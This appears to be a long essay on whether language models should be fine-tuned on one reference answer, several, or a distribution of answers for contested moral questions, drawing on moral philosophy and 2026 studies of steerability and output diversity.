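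Another argument for dilemmas starts from guilt. On this argument, Sartre's student would rightly feel guilty whether he left or stayed, and guilt is appropriate only after doing wrong, so he would do wrong either way. But he may have reason to feel only regret. An army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating his leg with too little anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student's feeling is guilt assumes that he faces a dilemma, which is what the argument should prove. Fives (2024) raises a related objection to Williams, that it takes a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The argument doesn't establish that dilemmas exist, but both sides accept that some painful feeling is fitting.

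Whether the daughter faces a dilemma depends on what honesty requires. If her only duties are not to lie and not to cause needless pain, A causes needless pain and B is a lie, but C may do neither, in which case she faces no dilemma. If she also owes her father a truthful reply to a sincere question, C breaks a duty too.

A model can still recommend something in a dilemma. Marcus suggests that when both choices are morally acceptable, a person may decide on grounds that aren't moral, such as the kind of person she wants to be. But the model shouldn't pretend that nothing is lost. "Say she's at the shops, it does no harm" would be a bad reference answer even if B were a reasonable choice. A rubric can give points for acknowledging what the father loses, but a bare verdict or a list of target shares can't include this. Marcus's point about arranging one's life also suggests advice that A, B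 and C all omit. The daughter could look for whatever prompts the question, perhaps an empty chair at teatime, and try to change it so that he asks less often.

### Correct from a standpoint

Relativists hold that a moral claim is correct or incorrect only by the standards of some community or outlook. Two conflicting answers to a moral question could then each be correct by the standards of a different community, with no neutral standard to decide between them.

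Williams's work contains a more limited idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he defended the notion of thick concepts, such as "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude", which both describe an act and guide action. A culture that has worked out when such a word applies can have real ethical knowledge in those terms, which it loses if it loses the concept. People who learned "lie" as the Mental Health Foundation's panel uses it and people who learned Bok's broader definition might disagree about whether B is a lie, and each group could be right in its own terms.

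Relativism fits badly with a distributional target, though it may seem to support one. If A is correct by the daughter's standards and B by someone else's, a model that gives her B 30 percent of the time is incorrect by her standards 30 percent of the time. Relativism favours steerability, or a reference answer that names its standpoint. An answer such as "By the panel's standard, start as close to the truth as you can" is simply true or false, even for people who reject that standard.

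An answer can vary from person to person without being relative in this sense. Two fathers may need different answers because they react differently to the news. A realist can agree with that, since the same moral standard applies to both.

### Reasonable disagreement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about religion, philosophy and morality, because the evidence is complicated, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their experiences shape their judgement. He concluded that citizens should justify their basic political arrangements with reasons that others could reasonably accept, not by appeal to one contested doctrine. Rawls is often cited in support of moral pluralism, but his argument is about why people disagree and how citizens should justify political arrangements when they do.

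Rawls deliberately left open which doctrine is true. A person who holds A can think that B is mistaken, that its supporters are reasonable, and that it would be wrong to force A on them. Reasonable disagreement limits what people may impose on one another whether or not one of the answers is correct, so it doesn't show that several are.

How far Rawls's argument applies to a reference answer depends on how much the answer imposes on people. Rawls was writing about state power, and the daughter can ignore a model's advice or ask someone else, so a developer who trains on A hasn't forced A on her. The voice assistant is a harder case because the father didn't choose its policy and may be unable to question its replies. A supporter of A who took Rawls's argument seriously might still let each family choose the assistant's reply.

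### Whether a moral benchmark needs a moral truth

A more direct objection to reference answers is that they make no sense unless there are moral facts for them to record. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, make this case about benchmarks, which combine a dataset with a metric for comparing models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To score a model's answers as correct, researchers need a ground truth to compare them with.
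2. In ethics, that ground truth would consist of moral facts that researchers are able to know.
3. Experts disagree about whether there are any such facts. Emotivists think that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Error theorists think that all moral claims are false.
4. Researchers who build moral benchmarks are therefore taking a contested philosophical position for granted.

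LaCroix and Luccioni add that if moral realism is false, benchmarking ethics is impossible. The same reasoning would apply to SFT, since cross-entropy also compares a model's output with a text that developers treat as correct.

The fourth step is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a benchmark score as a measure of how ethical a model is. LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Its data describe what people say about such cases, but it doesn't follow that a car ought to do what most of them chose.

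The claim of impossibility is much weaker, because a ground truth doesn't have to be a moral truth. The answer key to a British driving test marks "on the left" as correct because that is the convention, whether or not the left is morally better than the right. A dataset can similarly record what the Alzheimer's Society advises in cases like the daughter's, or what a company has decided its model should say. Those records can be accurate even if emotivism is true. A high score then shows that the model follows the advice or policy, but doesn't show whether the advice or policy is good.

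LaCroix and Luccioni propose something close to this. They want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, because values clearly belong to somebody and researchers would have to say whose they are. A reference answer with a named author and a stated purpose meets that demand. But calling the answer a policy doesn't remove the moral question, because somebody still has to choose the policy and the daughter can ask whether they chose well.

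The argument also treats the alternatives to realism as if they had the same result. If relativism is true, there can be a ground truth for each standpoint. If error theory is true, every moral claim is false, and a model could get full marks by labeling them all that way. Such a benchmark would be useless even though it had a ground truth.

A second argument is about dilemmas such as the trolley problem, which LaCroix and Luccioni say "have no right answer, by design". They conclude that using them as test questions is a category mistake. Philosophers did design many of these cases to bring out conflicts between theories, and Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case to think about abortion, a subject on which readers were more likely to have made up their minds. But a case designed for such a purpose can still have a right answer. Kant, Mill and the philosopher W. D. Ross all assumed that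 an adequate moral theory would leave no genuine dilemmas. The claim that these cases have no right answer is therefore contested, and LaCroix and Luccioni object to realism on the same ground.

Their last argument applies whether or not there are moral facts. The world contains endless unusual situations, and no dataset can include them all. Even a thousand versions of the daughter's question would not cover every father. Mistakes in rare situations may do great harm, whereas a chess program's mistake in an unfamiliar position can only lose a game. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a high score will behave well everywhere. But incomplete coverage doesn't make a benchmark impossible, since medical examinations don't cover every patient either and still measure something.

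### Realism with many texts, anti-realism with one

Moral realism doesn't by itself imply that only one text is correct. If it is a moral fact that the daughter should tell her father the truth, that fact determines the verdict but not the wording. It may not determine how much to explain either, since a true answer can be too long or too cold to help her.

Moral realism also allows for more than one correct answer. It could be a fact that A, B and C are all permissible, or that A and B are on a par. Chang presents parity as a relation between the options themselves, not as a sign of our ignorance. A realist who accepted either claim could train a model on one text, on several separate texts or on a multi-view answer without recording anything false.

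Someone who rejects moral realism can still have good reasons to choose one reference answer. An emotivist who strongly disapproves of deceiving people with dementia may want every model to recommend A, and can defend this by describing what it is like to discover the deception. A company with no view about moral facts may adopt C because the fewest people object to it, or because two sisters should get the same advice. A relativist who builds a model for one care home can use that home's written policy as the standard and treat its answer as the only correct one.

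The choice of target therefore depends less on whether moral facts exist than on what the developer thinks of the omitted answers. A developer who thinks B is a mistake will be glad if training on A drives B's probability towards zero. One who thinks B is permissible, or on a par with A, has no reason to want that, and may regret it if the model can no longer make a good case for B when the daughter asks for one.

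## Whether training on one answer costs the model the others

A model that always advises the daughter to tell her father the truth (A) might still make a good case for the kind untruth (B) when she asks for one. Each training step on A lowers B's probability as a reply to her original question, but may not do so for a different request, such as "Help me word a comforting answer about the shops." Training on A could therefore cause two kinds of loss. In default collapse, the model's answers to a neutral question concentrate on one view. In steerability loss, the model becomes worse at taking another view when a user tells it to. A developer who deliberately chose A wants the model to give A by default, but has no reason to want it to fail when someone asks for B.

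The results of three studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much a model loses through training. In one, models trained on a single viewpoint almost completely stopped following the opposite one. In another, the loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depended on where the training answers came from. In the third, more SFT brought the variety of models' answers closer to the variety of people's answers.

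### Training on one side of a value conflict

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. Each question offers two actions at opposite ends of one of six cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Another is whether to defend your view against a team leader or defer to the leader's experience. Both actions are reasonable, so a model that can no longer choose one of them has lost an acceptable answer.

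The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each value, which made twelve runs per model. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. Within a run, the reference answer was always on the same side. The researchers then gave each model three tests on questions it hadn't trained on:

- **Default:** the model chooses an action with no guidance.
- **Steerability:** the prompt describes a principle and tells the model to follow it. A question counts as a success only if the model follows the principles of both sides.
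- **Recognition:** the prompt describes a principle and asks which action fits it. Again, the model has to be right for both sides.

The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1. The last column gives the averages after a further round of training on recognition questions, which had twice as many steps as the one-sided SFT.

| Test | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
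|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The starting default is exactly 50 percent because each value has one run in each direction. Steerability had already fallen to 27 percent after 48 training steps, about a tenth of the first pass through the data.

The training carried over to new topics. The researchers kept every question about work and family out of the training data, yet the trained models chose the trained side on 99 percent of those questions and were steerable on only about 1 percent. If the same thing happened with honesty, training on A could affect advice about job references as well as dementia.

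The loss was much smaller when the models wrote their own answers. The researchers removed the two options, told each model to argue for the side it had been trained against, and had another model rate the result from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully supports the requested side. The average rating fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after. So models that almost never picked that side's action from a list still leaned towards it in writing when told to. This result is more relevant to the daughter, because she wants written advice.

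Default collapse can also occur without much loss of steerability. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and varied how strongly the training held the model to its starting behaviour. At every setting, the model almost always gave the trained side by default. Steerability stayed above 80 percent under the strongest restraint but fell below 25 percent under the weakest. With strong restraint, a developer could therefore make A the usual answer and keep most of the model's ability to give B.

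The effect was weaker on a second dataset, which used Pew survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans took opposite positions. After SFT towards one group's answers on political questions, steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. The model was poor at both tasks before training, so its scores had less room to fall.

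### Whether the model had forgotten the other side

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which action fits, or because it can but still chooses the side it was trained on. On CDEval, most of these failures occurred on questions where the model also failed to identify the fitting action. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* interprets this as evidence that the second cause explains only a small share of the failures.

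But forgetting alone can't explain recognition scores this low. A model that guessed at random would get both halves of a recognition question right about 25 percent of the time, and the trained models did so only 11 percent of the time. A model that picks the trained action whatever the prompt asks gets exactly one half right and scores zero. Much of the apparent failure to recognise the other side may therefore be a tendency to choose one kind of action, which training on hundreds of similar prompts would encourage.

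The speed of the recovery also suggests the knowledge was still there. When the researchers trained the collapsed Llama-3.1 models only on recognition questions, both recognition and steerability passed 90 percent after a small number of steps. The trained side remained the default on at least 92 percent of questions in ten of the twelve runs, but that share fell to 35 percent in one run.

The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the repair may partly come from the models learning to handle that kind of prompt. The test compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, but in seven of the twelve repaired models those two letters together had less than a fifth of the total probability. Written answers recovered too, with an average steering score of 6.63, but about 13 percent of them were invalid, and in one run 79 percent were.

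Recognition training is still promising for developers who use single reference answers, because a recognition question can have one correct answer even when the moral question behind it is contested. Even a strict opponent of lying can agree that the answer to "Which of these replies would suit someone who puts comfort before honesty?" is B. A developer could therefore train on A as advice and on B as the answer to this question without contradiction. The experiment only tested recognition questions as a way to repair the loss, so it doesn't show whether including them from the start would prevent it.

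### Two teachers or many sources

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied a more realistic kind of narrowness, in which a few language models write most of the reference answers. They used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released versions from each stage of training. Two lines of the model, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, but with different data. Think's SFT data had about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning, all from two teacher models. Instruct's had 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, from a broader mix of sources.

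The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and measured the average distance between the vectors. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

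The broader data affected the timing of the loss more than its total size. A third line, which skipped SFT and DPO and used only reinforcement learning, kept 93 percent of the diversity, but its variants solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think.

Diversity fell more on PRISM, a set of prompts that Karouzos and colleagues used to test whether training imposes one perspective on contested topics. Both the Think and Instruct lines ended with 78 percent less diversity than the base model. SFT accounted for 75 percentage points of the loss in Think and 65 in Instruct, so the broader data did little to preserve diversity on the kind of question most like the daughter's.

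The 62 and 38 percent figures are also hard to compare directly, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model rather than the base model. The 38 percent is the diversity still missing after a second round of SFT had restored some of it. This suggests that broader data can partly reverse a narrowing, but it doesn't show how much diversity a base model would lose if it trained only on the broader data. The two datasets also differ in more than their number of sources, since only one contains reasoning.

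Karouzos and colleagues point out that a loss of semantic diversity does not always mean a loss of viewpoints. The measure compares separate answers, so it misses different views within a single answer, as in the longer answers that *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* examined. It can also miss disagreement between answers. The vectors of the final Think model's answers to PRISM prompts had moved close together, but a classifier still labelled the answers as contradicting one another more often than agreeing. The contradictions could reflect a range of opinions or incoherence.

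Some of the lost variety came from bad answers. GPT-4.1 mini preferred both final models' answers to PRISM prompts over the base model's more than 90 percent of the time. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers could separate the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among the correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers made up 83 percent of the loss on a test of following instructions, but less than 10 percent on a programming test. Separating the two for the daughter's question requires first deciding which answers are acceptable. A model's diversity falls whether it stops telling her that her mother has left him (D) or stops suggesting B.

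### The collision ratio

To decide whether a model has too little variety, one needs to know how much it should have. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, take the variety among people as the standard. Their measure is the collision probability, C, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For the invented population it is

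C = 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38

A model that gives A a probability of 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each has a collision probability of 0.96. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the population's, in this case 0.96 / 0.38, or about 2.5. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, meaning the model repeats answers more often than people do, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has a ratio of 0.88, so its answers are slightly more varied than the population's.

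The ratio measures only how much the answers repeat, so a ratio of 1 doesn't show that they are right. A model that recommends D 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent also has a ratio of exactly 1. A developer therefore has to compare the shares as well.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model close enough to the population in KL divergence must also have about the right amount of variety:

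|C(model) − C(population)| ≤ √KL(population ‖ model)

The proof has three steps.

1. A collision is an event that can happen when someone draws a pair of answers. The model and the population can't differ on the probability of any event by more than their total variation distance, which is defined as the largest such difference.
2. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.
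3. Since the two answers in a pair are independent, the KL divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers. The two and the half cancel, which leaves the bound.

Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The KL divergence is about 0.021, so the bound allows a gap of at most 0.145. The actual gap is 0.065. For the model that gives A 98 percent, the divergence is 1.28 and the bound is above 1. That rules out no gap, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

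The bound is useful because SFT on answers drawn from the population reduces this same KL divergence. With enough data and successful training, the variety has to come out right. With little data it may not, and a second formula shows why. If many developers each draw their own sample from the population and train a model on it, the average gap is

average C(model) − C(population) = variance + |b|² + 2 p·b

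Here p stands for the population's shares and b is the average error in the models' probabilities. The variance measures how much the models differ from one another.

In an extreme case, each developer asks one random person and trains on that answer until the model gives it with probability 1. Half of the models then always answer A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C. Averaged across models, the probabilities are exactly right, so b is zero, but each model has a collision probability of 1. The entire gap of 0.62 is variance. If every developer picks A instead, the models don't differ and the variance is zero, but the other two terms are 0.38 and 0.24, which again add up to 0.62. Choosing the reference answer by lottery may be fairer than always choosing A, but it leaves each model just as repetitive.

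The variance and |b|² can't be negative, so they can only increase repetition. The last term can increase or reduce it. For a model that starts by giving each answer a third of the time, the last term is −0.09, which outweighs the |b|² of 0.05 and leaves the model slightly too varied. SFT therefore has no built-in tendency towards mode collapse when its data come from the population.

### Training on many people's answers

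The main experiment used three large opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each training example gave one respondent's demographic group, a question and its answer options, followed by the option that respondent chose. Skobelev and colleagues trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on samples ranging from about ten examples to more than a million.

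Before this training, three of the models were too repetitive, with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had a median ratio close to 1. With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, every model's median ratio was within 10 percent of 1 on every survey.

That is a small number for the General Social Survey, where the test covered 376 questions and 18,270 combinations of a question and a demographic group. There were about eight examples per question, and most combinations can't have had any, so the models must have pooled answers across groups or questions. This is encouraging for a developer who plans to train on 1,000 versions of the daughter's question with one person's answer to each, since that plan also depends on pooling.

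Training on too little data could make the model more repetitive. With small samples, Qwen3.5-2B's median ratio on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to as much as 2.22 before it recovered. A developer who collects a few dozen answers from different people may therefore see the same effect.

The models also learned which answers people give, as well as how much those answers vary. With all the data, the median total variation distance between a model's answers and people's fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The ratios stayed close to 1 for respondents whose answers the researchers kept out of training. But the test used the same questions as the training, so it doesn't show that the models would match people's opinions on new questions.

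Another experiment used complete computer programs, which are closer in length to written advice. The reference answers were programs people had submitted to coding contests that had passed the contests' checks, which have no equivalent for moral advice. Two programs rarely match exactly, so the researchers measured how similar their structures were instead. The four models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before training and from 0.92 to 1.00 after training, on the same set of problems.

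### Why the results differ

In all three studies, the models moved towards their training data. The data differed, and so did the standard for counting a loss.

| Study | Source of the training answers | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* | One side of a value conflict, every time | The model's abilities before training |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Two teacher models, or a broader mix | The base model's variety |
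| Skobelev and colleagues | Many survey respondents, one answer per example | The variety among people |

In the daughter's case, the first row corresponds to 1,000 answers that all advise A, the second to 1,000 answers by two writers with similar habits, and the third to 1,000 answers by different members of the population. All three datasets could have a single reference answer for each example, so using one answer per question can't by itself explain the losses.

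The standard matters because a model can lose variety and become more like people at the same time. The base model described earlier gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.20, so its collision probability is about 0.32. If SFT removes D and brings the other answers to the population's shares, the collision probability rises to 0.38, and the model's answers become less varied than the base model's but as varied as people's.

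The prompts also differed. Every survey prompt named a demographic group and the answers varied with the group, so training on them taught the models to fit their answers to a stated perspective, as Spectrum Tuning does. No prompt in the one-sided training named a perspective, so nothing in it rewarded the models for continuing to adapt their answers to one.

If a developer uses only A in SFT, ordinary preference training may not bring B back. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that SFT brings a model's stances into line with those in its training data, and that preference training with widely used datasets then changes them little or not at all. Artificial preference data could override these stances when the gap between preferred and rejected responses was deliberately made wide.

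Mixing viewpoints in the training data also preserves them less well in reward-based training than in SFT. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* reversed the preferred side on a random quarter of the questions before training a reward model. The reward model still scored the majority's side higher on most questions. Under the strongest reward pressure, the language model chose the majority's side 93 percent of the time, about as often as when the preferences were unanimous. With 45 percent of the questions reversed, it still did so 70 percent of the time. SFT on a 75/25 mixture would at least train the model toward those shares, but the study ran SFT only on one-sided data.

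### One long expert answer per question

None of the three studies trained a model on long, reasoned answers to moral questions, with one expert-written answer per question. A careful developer who favours a single reference answer would probably use such data, and there are reasons to expect either smaller or larger losses than in the experiments.

The one-sided training showed the model both options in every prompt, so the model practised choosing one side over the other hundreds of times. A reference answer that recommends option A need not mention option B. If it does, a good expert writing it will explain why some families choose B before advising against it, and learning to write that explanation may help the model recognise and argue for B later.

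An expert's verdicts would also vary more. The CDEval models could succeed by always choosing the same side, but an expert who tells the daughter to choose A might see nothing wrong with pretending to like a birthday present. A model trained on both answers can't do well by always choosing honesty, so it has to attend to the facts of each case. The CDEval models also trained on that one task alone, whereas a developer would mix moral questions with many other tasks, including requests to write from someone else's point of view.

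On the other hand, training on a long answer teaches the model the expert's reasons as well as the verdict. If the expert argues that deceiving people always wrongs them, the model may apply that argument to far more cases than training on a choice between two actions would affect. It could then describe B when asked but argue for it weakly. A test that only counts which option the model picks would not detect this.

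The theory has limited use for long answers. Two letters of advice almost never match word for word, so a researcher must group them by verdict or choose a measure of similarity before calculating a collision ratio. The bound also weakens with length, because the KL divergence adds up over the tokens. An average of only 0.01 nats per token gives 2 nats for a 200-token answer, and the bound is uninformative above 1 nat. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't informative for their own results on computer programs.

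A direct experiment would use the 1,000 versions of the daughter's question. Researchers would train one copy of a model on a single expert's answers, another on answers from many experts, and a third on multi-view answers, with the same amount of other training data for each. They would then ask each copy for the best case for B and have people who favour B judge the results. A developer can already run a smaller version by asking one model for that case before and after training it on A.

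## Whose judgements set the target and what each user receives

A developer who can train a model towards any mix of A, B and C still has to justify choosing 50, 30 and 20 percent. The obvious justification is that these are the shares of people who hold each view, but that leaves open why a view's popularity should decide how often a model gives it. The developer also has to consider what any one daughter should receive, because a mix that represents a population fairly may still treat her unfairly.

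### Popularity as a reason

The best argument for matching shares comes from voting theory. In the lottery voting that Amar (1984) describes, citizens vote as usual and one randomly drawn ballot decides the winner, so a candidate with 60 percent of the vote has a 60 percent chance of winning. *Democracy, political equality, and majority rule* (2010) argues that such a system is democratic and egalitarian without being majoritarian, because all voters have an equal chance to influence the outcome. A model with a distributional target runs a similar lottery for every user. Supporters of B get their answer 30 percent of the time, whereas under majority rule they would always lose to A.

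Choosing answers by how many people support them also seems to spare the developer a moral choice. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that disagreement between people and between theories leaves a gap in the justification for aligning a model with any particular norms. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes that answers to policy questions include a position when enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible it is. Under that rule, the developer includes B because many people favour it and doesn't have to judge its merits.

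But neither argument is enough to justify a distributional target. A rule for including views determines which ones an answer should mention, not how often the model should recommend each. And if disagreement means that people should have a say, the developer could ask them what policy the model should follow. They might well choose an answer that presents several views, or C every time.

Popularity could also matter as evidence of which answer is right. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) summarises the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns yes-or-no questions that have a right answer. If everyone in a group has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent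 of the time. A randomly chosen member is right only 60 percent of the time, so treating popularity as evidence again favours a single answer over sampling. In practice the evidence is weaker, because people with a shared culture make the same mistakes.

Majorities have also been badly wrong, as Talat and colleagues' example of slavery shows. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) holds that no survey or weighted vote can justify a conclusion that curtails fundamental rights. Even if 60 percent of carers thought it acceptable to lock the father in his room, that would give a model no reason to recommend it 60 percent of the time, or at all. The paper also addresses who was left out of a consultation and which arguments were considered. A survey about the daughter's question might easily omit people with dementia, who have the most at stake.

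*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* acknowledges a related criticism, that treating everyone's opinion equally under unequal conditions reproduces the status quo. If carers prefer B partly because care homes are short of staff, a model that matches their opinions will repeat a habit that nobody has defended. A view's popularity is therefore a good reason to make sure a model can explain it and to tell users how common it is, but a weak reason for the model to recommend it as often as people hold it.

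### Choosing the reference population

A developer who matches shares has to choose whose shares to match. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, show how much this choice can matter. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's replies to prompts about gender. People rating the same reply gave it different scores in about 85 percent of cases. Men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

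Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White and female participants improved by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points more on the measures tested than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants. But agreement within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a model trained on "women's ratings" learns an average that many women would dispute.

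The weight given to each group also affects the target, and therefore the model's advice, even if nobody's judgement changes. Suppose that 80 percent of professional carers and 20 percent of relatives would tell the father the truth. If the two groups count equally, the target for A is 50 percent. If they are weighted by size and relatives make up nine tenths of the population, the target is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 percent.

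Wu and Bodhwani use a similar hypothetical case to show that a model can match a whole population perfectly and still misrepresent everyone in it. Two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model reverses them:

| | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Group 2** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Both together** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

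If the groups are carers and relatives, the model usually advises carers not to tell the truth and relatives to tell it, the opposite of what each group thinks. A developer who checked only the overall shares would see a perfect score. A less extreme failure is probably more common, in which the model ignores who is asking and recommends A half the time. This model also matches the overall shares, but it is off by 0.3 for both groups.

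Checking each group separately would expose both errors, but every further division leaves fewer respondents per group. People also belong to several groups. For example, a daughter who works as a nurse would count as both a relative and a carer. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the simple weighted average doesn't work for overlapping groups.

Narrowing the population to one country doesn't usually produce a clear majority answer either. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined international survey questions country by country. In 56.8 percent of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60 percent support.

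### An impossibility result

If every choice of population leaves somebody out, perhaps no target can satisfy everyone. Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, try to prove this. They suppose that each group classes every possible answer as acceptable or unacceptable. A model achieves universal moral alignment if every group accepts every answer it might give. They make three assumptions:

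- **Internal consistency:** each group has a coherent moral framework that determines which answers it accepts.
- **Disagreement:** in some situation, one group accepts an answer that another rejects.
- **No opting out:** the model can't succeed by refusing to answer. In the formal version, at least one group has to accept each answer the model might give.

Habib and colleagues conclude that no single model can be aligned with all groups, but this doesn't follow from these assumptions. Suppose one group rejects A because it is cruel, another rejects B because it is a lie, and both accept C. All three assumptions hold, yet a model that always gives C satisfies both groups. Universal alignment is impossible only when no answer is acceptable to all the groups. Habib and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that the set of answers all groups accept "may be empty or degenerate".

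The argument does rule out satisfying everyone with a disputed answer. This is a serious problem for a distributional target, which includes A and B even when everyone would accept C.

A stronger assumption, strict intolerance, does make universal alignment impossible, because each group accepts only its own answer. Habib and colleagues say that a model built to maximise fairness or welfare would then give each of N answers with probability 1/N, which satisfies no group. They cite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about voters who misport their preferences and doesn't single out an even mixture. Maximising average welfare doesn't single it out either. With three groups, a model that always gives one group's answer satisfies that group all of the time, and an even mixture satisfies each group a third of the time. The average is one third in both cases, so the reason for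 mixing has to be fairness.

The last version allows for degrees of acceptance. Each group gives its favourite answer a value of 1 and every other answer a lower value, ε. It is satisfied if the average value of the model's answers reaches a threshold, τ. An even mixture of N answers has an average value for each group of

ε + (1 − ε) / N

This falls below the threshold when N is greater than (1 − ε) / (τ − ε). If ε is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, the limit is 2.25, so an even mixture satisfies both groups when there are two but none when there are three. If people mind each other's answers less and ε is 0.4, the mixture satisfies up to six groups.

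If a model recommends A, B and C in proportion to their support in the population, at rates of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the same calculation with ε at 0.1 gives an average value of 0.55 for supporters of A, 0.37 for supporters of B and 0.28 for supporters of C. Only the largest group reaches the threshold of 0.5. This target is meant to include minorities, but it would leave both minority groups dissatisfied, at least if they judge the model by its average answer.

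A multi-view answer can avoid this result because it gives the groups another text to judge, and they may all accept it. The strict opponent of lying might still object to including B. Steerability is another way to avoid the result. If the user's stated values are part of the situation, the model can give A to a daughter who puts honesty first and B to one who puts comfort first. This works if each group cares only about the advice its own members receive, but not if the opponent of lying objects to the model recommending B to anybody.

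Habib and colleagues recommend asking people which answers they could accept and which they would veto, because pairwise comparisons force people to pick a winner. This advice holds despite the gap in the paper's first proof. Comparisons can also favour C, through the Borda count, but they don't record whether anyone finds A or B unacceptable. Approval data would make it much easier to find an answer like C, or to discover that there isn't one.

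### Different verdicts by chance

A model that samples its answers may give two sisters opposite advice on the same question purely by chance. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a similar arrangement in law "checkerboard legislation". In his example, the law permits abortion for women born on even days of the month and forbids it for women born on odd days. Dworkin thought this violated integrity, the ideal that a state's laws should express one coherent set of principles. Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, objects more simply that the law treats people differently without a good reason.

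Marmor adds that arbitrary lines are sometimes justified. An election needs some cut-off date for voters' ages, even if there is no reason to choose that exact date. A defender of sampling therefore needs a reason for having a lottery at all. The philosopher John Broome gives one for goods that can't be divided. As Hedden and Raghavan explain, he thinks people with equal claims to such a good should have equal chances of getting it, and people with unequal claims should have chances in proportion to their claims.

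A district can have only one representative, so somebody has to lose, and a lottery spreads the losses. Advice is different because each daughter can have her own answer, and a supporter of B who has never met her loses nothing when she hears A. The lottery gives B's supporters a kind of public recognition, but it leaves a woman who wanted to know what to say to her father worse off.

The threat of a lottery may be more useful than the lottery itself, because it gives each side a reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament whose delegates represent moral theories in proportion to how likely each theory is to be right. Their preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option's share of the votes is its chance of winning. If the votes split as in the reference population, delegates for A would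 face a 30 percent risk of B, and delegates for B would face a 50 percent risk of A. Both might prefer to settle on C if they can negotiate, but a model that samples answers runs the lottery without any negotiation.

Marmor's main argument is against integrity. People reasonably hold conflicting moral doctrines, and a state that made all its laws fit one doctrine would be imposing it on everyone else. By analogy, a developer needn't worry if the reference answers on lying and assisted dying come from people with different moral outlooks. This argument supports variety between questions, but not giving two sisters different answers to the same question.

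Training on a single answer only partly removes chance from the answer each user receives. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict in each test constant and changed how the story was told or how the model had to respond. The verdicts of four models were fairly stable under superficial changes but very sensitive to point of view, and changes in the required response format reversed them most often. One sister might still get A and the other B because one asked for a quick verdict and the other for an explanation.

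### The same verdict for everyone

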